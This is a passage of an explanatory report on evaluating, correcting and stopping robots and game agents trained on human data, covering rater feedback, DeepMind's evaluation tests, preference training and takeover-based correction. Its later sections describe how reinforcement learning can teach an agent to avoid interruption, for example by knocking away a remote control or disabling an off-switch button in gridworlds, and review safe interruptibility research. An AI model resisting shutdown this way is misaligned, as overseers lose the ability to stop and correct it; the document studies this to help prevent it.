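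The method also worked on a real wheeled robot with an arm. The robot learned to pick up and place an object with about 130 labels over 20 hours, and to draw with 150 labels over six hours. Both policies started from five demonstrations. People still had to reset the scene, which the group's follow-up on real robots, *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (2023), addressed.

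In simulation, adding errors to the labels slowed learning, but the robot still reached the goal. Torne and colleagues argue that it would get there eventually even with no useful feedback, but that can take a long time. The software chooses a starting situation $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\alpha f(s)}$, where $f(s)$ is the distance the network assigns to $s$ and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the raters' feedback affects the choice. Suppose the feedback has led the network to assign a distance of 1 to a dead end and 6 to the only useful starting point. If $\alpha$ is 1 and these are the only two choices, the robot starts from the useful point about once in 150 attempts. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.5 raises that to about once in 13, but it also reduces the influence of good feedback. The tests with added errors used artificial labels, so they are weaker evidence about a crowd that shares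 a false belief.

HuGE also needs a goal that someone can specify as a state, such as a block on a marked spot. Many end states could satisfy "Put the cup near me", and deciding which ones count requires the same kind of judgement that raters originally supplied. An engineer might have to use one photograph of a well-placed cup as the goal, and the robot would then treat other good places as failures.

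The goal also leaves out how the robot should reach it. If it specifies only where the cup ends up, a run that spills half the tea is as good an example as one that spills none, and the policy may copy a detour that reached the goal. Raters can influence which routes the robot discovers, but they can't report a spill, because they can only choose which of two situations is closer to the goal.

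## Testing for behaviour that nobody intended

Suppose a robot delivers 90 cups out of 100 and knocks something over during 20 of those deliveries. Its success rate is 90%, the same as if it had knocked nothing over. The rate also leaves out what the robot does after the cup arrives and doesn't show whether the robot responded to the instruction or did what it usually does in that room.

People also often disagree about whether a task has been completed. When DeepMind had people attempt simple Playroom tasks that a program could score, they didn't score perfectly, partly because their idea of a finished task differed from the programmer's. In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) reviewed 100 attempts by people that raters had marked as failures. The team attributed 59 to the player and 41 to the rating. Of those 41, 11 were plain mistakes,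 15 involved something ambiguous, such as a shade of pink, and in 15 the rater had been too strict. For example, one rater failed a row of objects because a potted plant was lying on its side.

People averaged about 73% on this test, although practised players could get close to 100%. An agent that also scores 73% may fail for quite different reasons than people do. In 25 of the 100 human failures, the player hadn't attempted the task at all.

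### DeepMind's four tests

The easiest test is to compute the cloning loss automatically on recordings held back from training, but this loss can rank agents in the wrong order. In the Playroom, agents with interactive training predicted people's movements worse than agents that had only copied recordings, yet they did better on scripted tasks and raters judged them better.

One likely reason is that the loss penalises an agent for being more consistent than its demonstrators. If half of them pass a sofa on the left and half on the right, a policy that nearly always goes left scores badly, even though it delivers just as many cups.

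The loss also gives a pause as much weight as a grasp. Suppose a recording has 600 steps in which the player does nothing and one in which she grasps the cup. A policy that gives the grasp a probability of only 1% adds 4.6 to its loss and will hardly ever pick up the cup. If the policy also raises its probability for each pause from 90% to 91%, that lowers the loss by 6.6, so the total loss can fall even though the policy has become useless for picking up the cup.

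*Scripted tasks* measure success directly. DeepMind wrote six. In each, a program gives an instruction or asks a question, then checks the result. Agents had to go somewhere, lift an object, put one object near another, name a colour, count objects, and say whether something was in the room. Writing each check involves decisions that are hard to get right, such as how high an object must rise to count as lifted. No simple program can score an answer to "what are you looking at right now?"

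Agents can also learn the scripted tasks and little else, as the agent trained on scripted rewards did in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

DeepMind designed the *Standardised Test Suite* to use real requests without needing a person to play live. It works like this:

1. The team picks a moment in a recorded episode, such as just after the setter has asked for a ball from the shelf.
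2. The software rebuilds the room and makes the agent repeat the recorded solver's actions up to that moment.
3. The agent then acts freely for a fixed time, and the software records what it does.
4. Raters watch the recording and mark the first moment of success or failure.

The first version had 160 scenarios, ten for each of 16 kinds of request. The 2022 study of learned rewards used 162 scenarios, chosen at random from episodes where setters had tried to challenge the agent. Each agent attempted every scenario ten times, which gave 1,620 recordings to judge for each agent.

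The suite can't test whether the agent stops when told to or accepts a correction, because the recorded setter stands still and says nothing once the agent takes over. Raters also mark only the first success, so an agent that puts a cup on the table and then knocks it off can still pass. Guessing also inflates some scores. An agent without vision did reasonably well on the questions, many of which have only a few possible answers, but failed nearly all the instructions.

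In live tests, people give the agent instructions and judge the results. DeepMind used about 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent, or more than 180 hours of play. Testers can interrupt the agent or change their minds, so they could discover that it doesn't stop when interrupted, but only if they think to try. Testers also tended to give weaker agents slightly easier instructions, which makes the scores harder to compare.

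DeepMind used rank correlation to measure how closely each cheaper test's ranking of the agents matched the ranking from live testing. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Test | Human time for each new agent | Rank correlation with live scores | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out recordings | None | 0.46 | Whether rare but important actions happen |
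| Scripted tasks | None, once written | 0.64 | Anything outside the six tasks |
| Standardised Test Suite | Less than a sixth of live testing | 0.81 | Replies to the agent, and events after the first success |
| Live use | About 2,200 episodes | Not applicable | Harm that the tester doesn't see or isn't asked about |

The suite is the best of the tests that are cheaper than live evaluation for choosing between agents. But the live score measures how often agents succeed, so even a test that correlated with it perfectly might miss side effects.

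### A network that predicts raters' verdicts

DeepMind also tried to replace the raters with a *learned evaluator*, a network that takes a recording and its instruction and estimates the probability of success. The team trained it only on episodes between two people, 93% of which raters had marked as successful. A network that always predicted "success" would be right on 93% of these episodes. To avoid rewarding this, DeepMind used *balanced accuracy*, the average of the network's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. Always predicting "success" gives a score of 50% on this measure.

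The evaluator's balanced accuracy was 82% on human episodes but only 62% on episodes from DeepMind's main agent. Human raters scored about 90%. Yet when DeepMind compared many agents, the evaluator's predicted success rates were close to the real ones and accounted for about 92% of the variation between agents.

Both results can be true because mistakes in opposite directions cancel in an average. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60 episodes out of 100:

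| | Evaluator answers "success" | Evaluator answers "failure" |
|---|---|---|
| 60 real successes | 42 | 18 |
| 40 real failures | 18 | 22 |

The evaluator correctly labels 70% of the successes and 55% of the failures, so its balanced accuracy is 62.5%. But its mistakes cancel out in the total: it gives the label "success" 60 times, which is the actual number of successes. If its mistakes nearly cancel for other agents too, it will rank the agents well.

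The same evaluator would be unreliable for identifying which episodes failed. Someone who watched only the 40 episodes it labelled as failures would miss 18 of the 40 real failures. Its ranking could also become unreliable if an agent found a new way to fail that looked like success. If the evaluator labelled 30 of the 40 real failures as successes instead of 18, the agent's predicted success rate would rise from 60% to 72% even though the agent had not improved.

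### Asking people which agent did better

When success has no clear threshold, it may be easier to ask which of two agents did better. The MineRL BASALT competition does this for tasks in the video game Minecraft that are hard to score with a program. Agents have to find a cave, make and photograph a waterfall, build a pen and put a pair of animals in it, or build a house that matches a village without damaging the village.

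In *BEDD*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues published 3,049 comparisons from the 2022 competition. The judges, 65 Mechanical Turk workers, spent 273 hours watching pairs of videos. The 17 players they compared were 13 teams' agents, a cloned agent, a random agent and two human experts. The TrueSkill rating system turned the judges' choices into a score for each player and an estimate of its uncertainty. The human experts scored 2.43 and 2.17, and the best agent, GoUp, scored 0.73. The cloned agent scored −0.32 and the random agent −1.35.

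The judges also answered separate questions, such as which player seemed more human or caused more harm. Their answers revealed faults that a success rate would not show. GoUp came closer than its rivals to the human players' rate of making waterfalls, but it chose poor locations and took poor photographs. Milani and colleagues expect a random agent to do badly on everything except avoiding harm, because an agent that achieves nothing also damages little. Comparisons of harm are therefore more informative between agents that complete similar amounts of work.

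*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares policies on physical robots at seven universities. A server picks two policies at random without revealing which they are. An evaluator then arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs one policy after the other from nearly the same starting position. She gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, says which she prefers and explains why.

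The evaluators made 612 such comparisons between seven policies publicly available in 2025. After each comparison, they scored the other five policies on the same task, which gave 4,284 attempts in total and a reference ranking. The ranking based only on the paired comparisons was closer to this reference than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The policies were generally better at moving, pushing and opening things than at using tools or handling cloth.

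In 11% of the comparisons, the evaluator's preference didn't match her progress scores. In one comparison, two policies had to push a cup, but both picked it up and put it on the table instead. One then returned to its starting position, while the other kept grabbing the cup. They got equal progress scores, but the evaluator preferred the one that stopped. The score is based on the most progress a policy made at any point, so it may not fall if the robot later undoes its work.

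The design also has limits as a test for unintended behaviour. Evaluators choose their own scenes and tasks, so the comparisons can't easily isolate the effect of one change, such as a different instruction in the same scene. Before a policy enters the pool, a specially trained evaluator tries it, ready to intervene if it might damage the robot. This is sensible, but it may keep the most dangerous behaviour out of the published results.

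### An audit for transmitted behaviour

A ranking shows which agent people prefer, but to find out whether an agent has picked up a particular habit, engineers have to test for that habit specifically. Four checks would help, and researchers have already tried parts of three of them.

One test is to change a single word of the instruction. Suppose a room always contains a red cup and a blue one, and 90% of the recorded instructions ask for the red cup. A robot that always fetches the red cup will succeed 90% of the time on a test with the same mix. If an engineer swaps the two colour words in every instruction, its success rate drops to 10%. She should run each version several times, because a policy that samples its actions at random may behave differently from one run to the next. She should also try changes that shouldn't matter, such as replacing "cup" with "mug".

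*LangForce* (2026) shows why this check is needed. A robot policy trained without any instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the task could usually be inferred from the image alone. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) applies the check by giving robot policies new but feasible instructions in familiar, unchanged scenes. The policies often repeated well-practised behaviour or chose objects that were common in training, regardless of the instruction.

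Replacing "pick up" with "don't touch" in an instruction would test whether a robot can refrain from acting when told to, which is more important for control. According to an automated summary of the RoboArena results, one of the strongest policies had trouble with tasks that required it to do nothing.

A rater or a program should **record side effects separately from success**, noting for each attempt what else the agent moved, spilled or broke, and whether it stopped when it had finished. The BASALT judges did some of this when they answered the question about harm. Luo and colleagues' simulator automatically recorded which drawer the robot had opened, which revealed a fault that a rising success rate had hidden. A simulator could flag every object that moved but wasn't part of the task, including a vase that fell over behind the agent. Someone would still have to review the list, because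 it would also include objects the agent was right to move, such as a chair in its way.

Training a policy with and without one group's recordings can help show whether that group contributed to a behaviour. If a robot carries cups with its thumb over the rim, an engineer could remove the recordings from one filming site, retrain the policy and see whether the habit becomes less common. She would also need to train a comparison policy with the same number of recordings removed at random, because having less data can itself change behaviour. Training results also vary by chance, so she should train each version several times.

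No published study seems to have used this method to trace an unwanted habit in an embodied agent to a group of contributors. The closest studies, such as the robomimic comparison of operators and DeepMind's test without orange ducks, were designed to answer other questions.

The comparison also needs many test deliveries. Suppose removing the group reduces the thumb-over-rim grip from 30% of deliveries to 20%. With 100 deliveries by each policy, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so the drop could easily be chance. With 400 each, it is about 3 points, and the drop would be fairly convincing. If every site has the habit, removing one site may make no difference.

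**Agents are best tested by raters who took no part in training.** People who supplied the demonstrations may not notice a habit they share, and people who marked the training episodes may repeat the mistakes the agent learned from. BASALT came close to separating these roles. Contracted players supplied its demonstrations and Mechanical Turk workers judged the agents, though Milani and colleagues don't discuss whether anyone did both.

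In RoboArena, evaluators didn't know which policy they were watching, so they couldn't easily favour their own. But some of them, including Pertsch, had helped create DROID, the robot dataset associated with these policies, and hiding a policy's name doesn't change an evaluator's existing idea of what counts as normal. Even new raters need to see the whole room, or they will miss the same spills that earlier raters missed.

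### How much a clean test proves

Suppose an auditor watches 300 independent episodes and sees no spills. If the true probability of a spill is $p$, the probability of 300 clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that the test still allows at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

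So the robot may still spill about one cup in 100. A handy approximation is that $n$ clean episodes allow a failure rate of up to about $3/n$:

| Independent episodes without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a household robot makes 20 deliveries a day, a 1% spill rate means a spill every five days. That may be tolerable for tea on a tiled floor, but it would be far too high for boiling water near a child. The auditor would need about 30,000 episodes without a spill to rule out a rate above one in 10,000.

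Repeated attempts in the same scene provide less evidence than attempts in different scenes. DeepMind's 1,620 recordings came from only 162 scenarios. If the recordings were all independent and none showed a particular fault, that fault could still occur up to 0.18% of the time. If all ten attempts at each scenario had the same outcome, there would be only 162 independent results, and the limit would be 1.8%.

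Statisticians often make a rough correction for this kind of repetition:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts, $m$ is the number per scenario, and $\rho$ measures how similar attempts at the same scenario are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the 1,620 recordings would provide as much information as about 295 independent episodes, and the limit would again be about 1%. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore usually test new rooms and requests before repeating old ones.

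The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every failure. If half the spills happen out of view, the true rate could still be as high as about 2% after 300 episodes without a visible spill. The limit also applies only to situations like those in the test. If all 300 cups were half full, the result is little evidence of how often the agent would spill from a cup filled to the brim.

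## Correcting, steering and stopping the trained agent

Suppose an audit finds that a robot carries 60% of its cups with a thumb over the rim and the rest by the handle. The engineers could train it to prefer the handle, instruct it to use the handle, seize its arm whenever the thumb goes to the rim, or retrain it without the recordings from which it learned the rim grip. Each remedy works only under certain conditions. For example, training a preference works only if the robot already uses the handle sometimes, and seizing the arm works only while people can still interrupt the robot.

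### Choosing one habit from a mixture

Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, took the procedure that companies use to turn a language model into a chatbot and applied it to an agent in Bleeding Edge, a team combat game. At the start of a match, players appear at one of four points on a small island and run to one of three launch pads, which throw them onto the main map. People use all three pads. The researchers wanted an agent that always used the pad they chose, and they worked in five steps:

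1. They cloned 9,875 hours of unfiltered human play. In 1,000 test runs, the clone reached a pad 56% of the time, most often the middle one, as people do. An agent that moved at random never reached any.
2. They trained the clone further on 300 successful runs, 100 to each pad. It then reached a pad 89% of the time and used the three more evenly.
3. They recorded 2,400 runs by this agent, and a program ranked them. Runs to the chosen pad came first, then runs to another pad, then runs that reached none. Within each group, shorter runs ranked higher.
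4. They fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to pairs of these runs.
5. They trained the agent by reinforcement learning for 9,600 episodes, about a day of play, with one score for each whole run.

About 100 comparisons, which a person could make in under an hour, were enough for the reward model to predict more than 90% of new ones correctly. The researchers had built the reward model from the agent's own network. At every dataset size, it did better than a version that started from a random encoding of the images. When the left pad was the target, the agents learned to go there consistently.

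Agents aiming for the right pad reached only about 40% success in the same time, though it looked just as easy to reach. Jelley and colleagues found that the agent they had started from rarely went there from the two right-hand starting points. Only 1% of its runs that ended at the right pad had begun at those points. If it used the three pads about equally, roughly 0.6% of its attempts from those points ended at the right pad. Training processed 16 episodes at a time, so at first only about one batch in 20 would have contained such a run to reward.

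The researchers solved this by first training the agent to imitate the 20% of recorded runs that the reward model scored highest, and then starting reinforcement learning. The agent learned to use the right pad within the same day's budget.

Preference training works well for selecting among an agent's existing behaviours, but badly for behaviour it hardly ever shows. If a robot grips the handle in 40% of its deliveries, a few hundred comparisons might be enough to make that its usual grip. If it has never gripped the handle, raters can't choose that grip because no comparison will show it.

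This test was also easy because the comparisons came from a program that judged consistently, the run took about ten seconds, and anyone could see which pad the agent had reached. Jelley and colleagues also warn that each stage of training makes the agent's behaviour less varied and can make it more brittle. An agent that always goes left may be harder to redirect when the left pad is the wrong choice.

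### Choosing by prompt

Engineers can also train a model on both good and bad behaviour, then instruct it to produce the good behaviour each time the robot works. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Physical Intelligence model that learned from failed attempts, clumsy demonstrations and takeovers as well as good demonstrations. People scored episodes for quality from 1 to 5 and marked the stretches that contained mistakes. During training, the model's instructions included these labels and the length of the episode. When the robot works, the instructions specify quality 5, no mistakes and a speed faster than about 85% of recorded episodes.

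To test the labels, Ai and colleagues trained eight models to fold T-shirts and shorts. They used the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the demonstrations, and trained one model with labels and one without on each set. The models trained with labels kept improving as worse demonstrations were added, but without labels the extra data could make them worse. Labelling could therefore replace some of the filtering that other projects do, and it would keep rare but useful methods in the data.

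The labels help only with faults that people recognise. If nobody marks a thumb over the rim as a mistake, asking the agent for "no mistakes" won't prevent it.

Ai and colleagues also gave the robot instructions that went against its training data. The recordings showed people putting rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub, and the researchers asked the robot to put the rubbish in the tub and the dishes in the bin. They also asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, when the recordings only showed food going the other way. The new model did much better than its predecessors, which tended to repeat the familiar task. For the microwave task, it needed a second model to generate pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. These are good results for directing a robot, but a robot that follows such instructions depends heavily on the judgement of the person giving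 them.

### Takeovers as lessons

A robot that never uses the handle needs someone to show it how. It also needs lessons in the situations that its own mistakes create, which ordinary demonstrations leave out. In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects such lessons in a loop:

1. The clone acts, and the software records the situations it gets into.
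2. An expert gives the action she would have taken in each one.
3. The software adds her answers to the dataset, retrains the clone and returns to step 1.

They showed that the expected number of spoiled steps can then grow in proportion to the episode's length instead of its square, as long as the expert could recover from a mistake with few further spoiled steps.

Step 2 is awkward when the agent has a body. A driver can't easily say how far she would turn the wheel while the car steers itself and doesn't respond to her. In human-gated DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, she watches, takes the wheel when she judges it necessary, and hands it back when the car is safe. The clone learns from the stretches she drove. This is much easier for her, but the dataset covers only the mistakes she notices in time.

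In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind sent its co-pilots' takeovers to raters, whose marks trained the reward model. The takeovers also helped the team find difficult scenarios for its test suite. They weren't included in the cloning loss, which used only episodes between two people. DeepMind didn't report how much the takeovers contributed to the agent's improvement.

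Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, combined takeovers with practice on real robots. They first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For each new task, the robots then made many attempts, some with an operator ready to take over. From people's success labels, a second network, the *value function*, learned to predict how many steps remained until success. The software used it to estimate whether a stretch of movement had gone better or worse than expected:

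$$A = (\text{steps left before}) - (\text{steps left after}) - (\text{steps taken})$$

Suppose the predicted number of steps remaining is 200 before the robot turns a shirt over and 120 afterwards, and turning it takes 50 steps. The robot has done 80 steps' worth of work in 50, so $A = +30$. If the shirt slips and the prediction afterwards is still 190, $A = -40$. Movements with an advantage above a threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to predict both kinds of movement, and when the robot is working, the software gives it the positive label.

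| Task | Data from the robots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no takeovers | 50% more items folded per hour, over 90% success |
| Assembling boxes | Two rounds, each with 600 attempts alone and 360 with takeovers | Twice as many boxes per hour, about 90% success at folding and labelling |
| Making espresso, folding varied laundry | Attempts alone and with takeovers | More than twice the output per hour, about half the failures |

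Physical Intelligence also had one robot make espresso for 13 hours without stopping, and another fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These are the company's own results, but they are much stronger evidence than earlier successes with small robots following a ball, because the tasks are long and involve cloth, cardboard and hot liquid.

These results are weaker evidence for takeovers in particular, because the main comparisons add practice and takeovers at the same time, and the T-shirt robots improved without any takeovers. Amin and colleagues use takeovers only to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself. They leave finer details, such as speed, to practice.

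### Whether the operator's habits come too

Amin and colleagues label every correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts. They say this is reasonable if experts "always provide good corrective actions", but acknowledge that even expert operators can't guarantee consistent quality. The rule therefore removes the value function's check on corrections, through which one person's habits enter the data.

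A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a robot puts its thumb over the rim in 30% of deliveries, and an operator who takes over does so in 90%. The robot makes 600 deliveries alone, and the software labels 70% of them positive regardless of grip, giving 420 positive examples, of which 126 show the thumb over the rim. The operator adds 360 corrections, all labelled positive, of which 324 show it. In total, 450 of the 780 positive examples show it, or 58%, so further training would nearly double how often the robot does this.

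Most of this increase comes from the number of corrections rather than the rule about labels. The rule matters more when the operator's habit is worse than the robot's. If the thumb grip is slower, the value function will tend to give it a lower value when the robot acts on its own, but the operator's slow grips will still count as good.

No one seems to have measured this effect directly in a trained robot. Engineers could look for it by having two operators with different grips correct two copies of the same robot. To reduce the risk, they could rotate operators and record who made each correction.

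Practice can also remove a habit. Amin and colleagues laid an orange T-shirt flat in a position from which their robot often folded it with the collar facing down. They counted an attempt as a success only if the collar faced up and was centred. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human takeovers or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. This is good evidence that people can correct a specific fault in a physical robot, but someone had to notice the fault first, and the test used one shirt in one starting position.

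### How an agent could learn to avoid being stopped

Correcting a robot by hand depends on being able to interrupt it, and reinforcement learning can work against this. Suppose a robot earns 1 for delivering a cup, and its owner stops it in half of its runs because a child is in the way. Stopped runs earn nothing. On one run the robot happens to knock the remote control behind a cupboard, and after that nobody can stop it. If the detour past the remote takes $k$ extra steps and the owner stops the robot with probability $p$, the detour pays when

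$$\gamma^k > 1-p$$

With a discount factor of 0.96 and a 50% chance of being stopped, the robot gains by taking a detour of up to 16 steps to avoid being stopped. If the owner stops it in only 5% of runs, a detour of more than one step isn't worthwhile. So the incentive is strongest in a robot that people have to stop often. The robot can learn to take the detour without any concept of being switched off, because training reinforces whatever the robot did on the runs that earned more reward.

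*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes one in which the agent can press a button that disables its off-switch. It also notes that an agent may gain by getting itself switched off. A reward like the one for π*0.6, which subtracts a point for every step, could encourage either behaviour, depending on how engineers score interrupted episodes. If a stopped episode ends with no further penalty, the robot loses fewer points by being stopped early. If it counts as a failure, the large penalty for failing gives the robot a reason to avoid being stopped.

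### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, work out which learning rules do not create this incentive. They consider an operator who sometimes presses a "big red button" that overrides the agent's actions. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if, in the long run, it still learns the behaviour that would be best without further interruptions, which means it does not avoid the button or seek it out.

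Q-learning has this property because its update uses $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the value of the best next action, whether or not the robot takes it. A similar rule called Sarsa lacks the property because its update uses $Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$, the value of the next action the robot actually performs, even if a person forces it.

Suppose a robot enters a corridor, where continuing is worth 5 and turning back is worth 1. Entering itself earns no reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. A person in the corridor makes the robot turn back half the time. Q-learning values entering at $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, with or without the person. Sarsa values it at $0.9 \times (0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 1) = 2.7$ on average. If a longer route is worth 4, the Sarsa robot learns to take it, while the Q-learning robot keeps using the corridor, where the person can stop it.

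Orseau and Armstrong proved that Sarsa needs only a small change to become safely interruptible. After an interruption, the update can replace the forced action with one that the agent's own policy would have chosen. They also extended the result to ideal agents that no computer could run.

The guarantee has conditions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the operator can't interrupt all the time, because the agent has to keep exploring. The chance that an interruption takes effect may approach 100% only in the long run. The software must also record the forced movement as the action taken. If the log shows "move forward" but the next image shows the robot back at the door, a robot trained with Q-learning will learn that moving forward in this corridor leads back to the door, and it will avoid the corridor too.

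Many current agents don't use Q-learning. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy-gradient methods among those that need modification to be safely interruptible, and Jelley and colleagues used one of them, REINFORCE, for their final step. If someone had stopped their agent during training, and the reward model had scored stopped runs low, training would have favoured routes on which nobody stopped it. Pure cloning uses no reward, so it can't create this incentive, but a clone would still copy demonstrators who kept working after being told to stop.

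Training on human preferences may help prevent an agent from learning to avoid interruption. *Parenting* (2019) tested an agent in a grid world with a square where it had a 50% chance of being frozen for the rest of the episode, and a button that removed this risk. An agent rewarded only for speed would learn to press the button. The researchers trained their agent with 50 queries to a "parent" who never preferred a clip in which the agent avoided interruption. In 100 repetitions, the trained agent never pressed the button.

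This works because the parent can recognise the button. But in a kitchen, a robot that keeps the table between itself and its owner might just seem to be taking a convenient route.

The evidence for the problem consists of proofs and grid worlds. *Enter the Matrix* (2017), for example, describes an agent that earns 10 points for each step in a blue cell and loses one for each step elsewhere. If a person drives it away for 20 steps, it loses 220 points compared with staying. A ten-step trip to disable the person's button would lose it only 110, and it would need to make the trip only once. These experiments used neither robots nor characters in realistic 3D worlds, so the risk for the embodied agents in this field is inferred rather than observed.

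DeepMind's agent had little opportunity to learn to avoid interruption, because it practised against recordings, with nobody there to interrupt it. Researchers looking for this behaviour would do better to study robots that operators interrupt during practice. Fewer takeovers would normally count as progress, so the researchers would have to check whether the robot was making fewer mistakes or making them where the operator couldn't see.

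### Taking a behaviour out

A robot may stop doing something without losing the ability to do it, so a new instruction or more training could bring back a dangerous behaviour.

| Remedy | What it changes | How the behaviour could return |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the start without the recordings | The examples the policy learns from | Other data contain the same habit |
| Further training | How often the policy produces the behaviour | A different prompt, a new situation or more training |
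| Limits on force or speed | What the body can do | Someone removes the limit |

Retraining is the most thorough remedy, but it works only if engineers find every source of the unwanted behaviour. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 partly on episodes that π*0.6 had recorded while practising. If the older model had picked up a demonstrator's habit, deleting her recordings would leave the habit in those episodes, and the new model could still learn it. Engineers would need to trace data produced by trained policies as well as by people, and retrain any reward model that favoured the habit.

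Further training takes less compute than retraining from scratch, but it leaves more of the old behaviour recoverable. Jelley and colleagues changed only the last layer of their agent's network, so restoring the old layer would restore the old agent exactly. The π*0.6 model learns from actions labelled negative as well as positive, so giving it the negative label might bring back the kind of fold that practice had made rare. The robot's 97% success rate was measured under its normal label, so it doesn't show how the robot would fold under the negative one.

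An engineer could test whether a corrected robot has lost a habit by trying to bring the habit back. She could train that robot and one that never had the habit on the same few examples of it. If the corrected robot learns the habit much faster, it has probably kept some of what it learned before.

Limits on force and speed don't change the policy, so they don't remove unintended behaviour, but they also apply to behaviour that nobody has discovered. The energy of a moving arm is $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, so cutting its top speed from 1 metre per second to 0.25 cuts the energy of a collision to a sixteenth. A speed limit won't stop a robot from putting its thumb in the tea or slowly pouring boiling water on someone. A limit can also put the robot into situations it never met in training, because its arm arrives later than it did then. An emergency stop needs some thought too, since cutting the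 power to an arm that is holding a hot pan may make it drop the pan.

### Does human data make an agent easier to control?

One view is that human data makes agents more controllable, because an agent that learned from people behaves in familiar ways and stays close to a starting policy that engineers can study. The opposing view is that it makes them less controllable, because nobody specified what the agent should learn from the data or can list what it learned.

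The first view is well supported for directing and correcting agents. Jelley and colleagues could steer their agent with so few comparisons because it already moved like a player, whereas a random agent never reached a pad. Amin and colleagues restarted from the same pretrained model in each round of practice because they found this helped avoid drift. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments, wrong choices grew more common as the policy moved away from its starting point, which also suggests that staying close to it is useful.

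But starting from a known policy is safe only to the extent that people know how it behaves. Jelley and colleagues had measured how often their starting policy reached each pad, but they discovered its weakness from the right-hand starting points only when training failed. Staying close to a starting policy also preserves any unwanted behaviour it has.

Human data also doesn't guarantee familiar movements. Ai and colleagues had their model fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms that had never been used for laundry. In the training data, people operating smaller robots had often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but the model gripped the cloth from straight above. It succeeded 80% of the time, about as often as expert operators trying those arms for the first time. The new grip suited the larger arms better, but someone who had watched all the demonstrations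 might not have predicted it.

Nobody can list what these agents have learned. Watching the 9,875 hours of Bleeding Edge recordings for eight hours a day would take more than three years. Ai and colleagues say their dataset is so large that it is hard to determine even which tasks the model has seen before. This makes the model's reliability hard to predict, since it often succeeds more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks but only 60–80% on new ones.

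Still, agents trained without human data are not necessarily easier to understand. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle rode in circles, which nobody had specified, even though its reward was a short formula. A programmer can read such a formula in a minute and still fail to foresee the behaviour that training will produce. When a fault appears in an agent trained on human recordings, an investigator can at least search the recordings, and labels such as those in π0.7 provide a partial index.

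On this evidence, human data makes an agent easier to direct towards things people already do, and easier to correct once someone notices a fault. It helps much less with predicting rare behaviour. Whether people can stop the agent depends mainly on the learning rule, how interrupted episodes are scored, and the hardware.

The studies described here don't directly compare agents trained on human data with agents trained on a programmed reward. Researchers could do this by training one of each until they were equally good at a task. People who had watched both agents for an hour would then predict what each would do in a room it had never seen, and try to stop it with verbal instructions.
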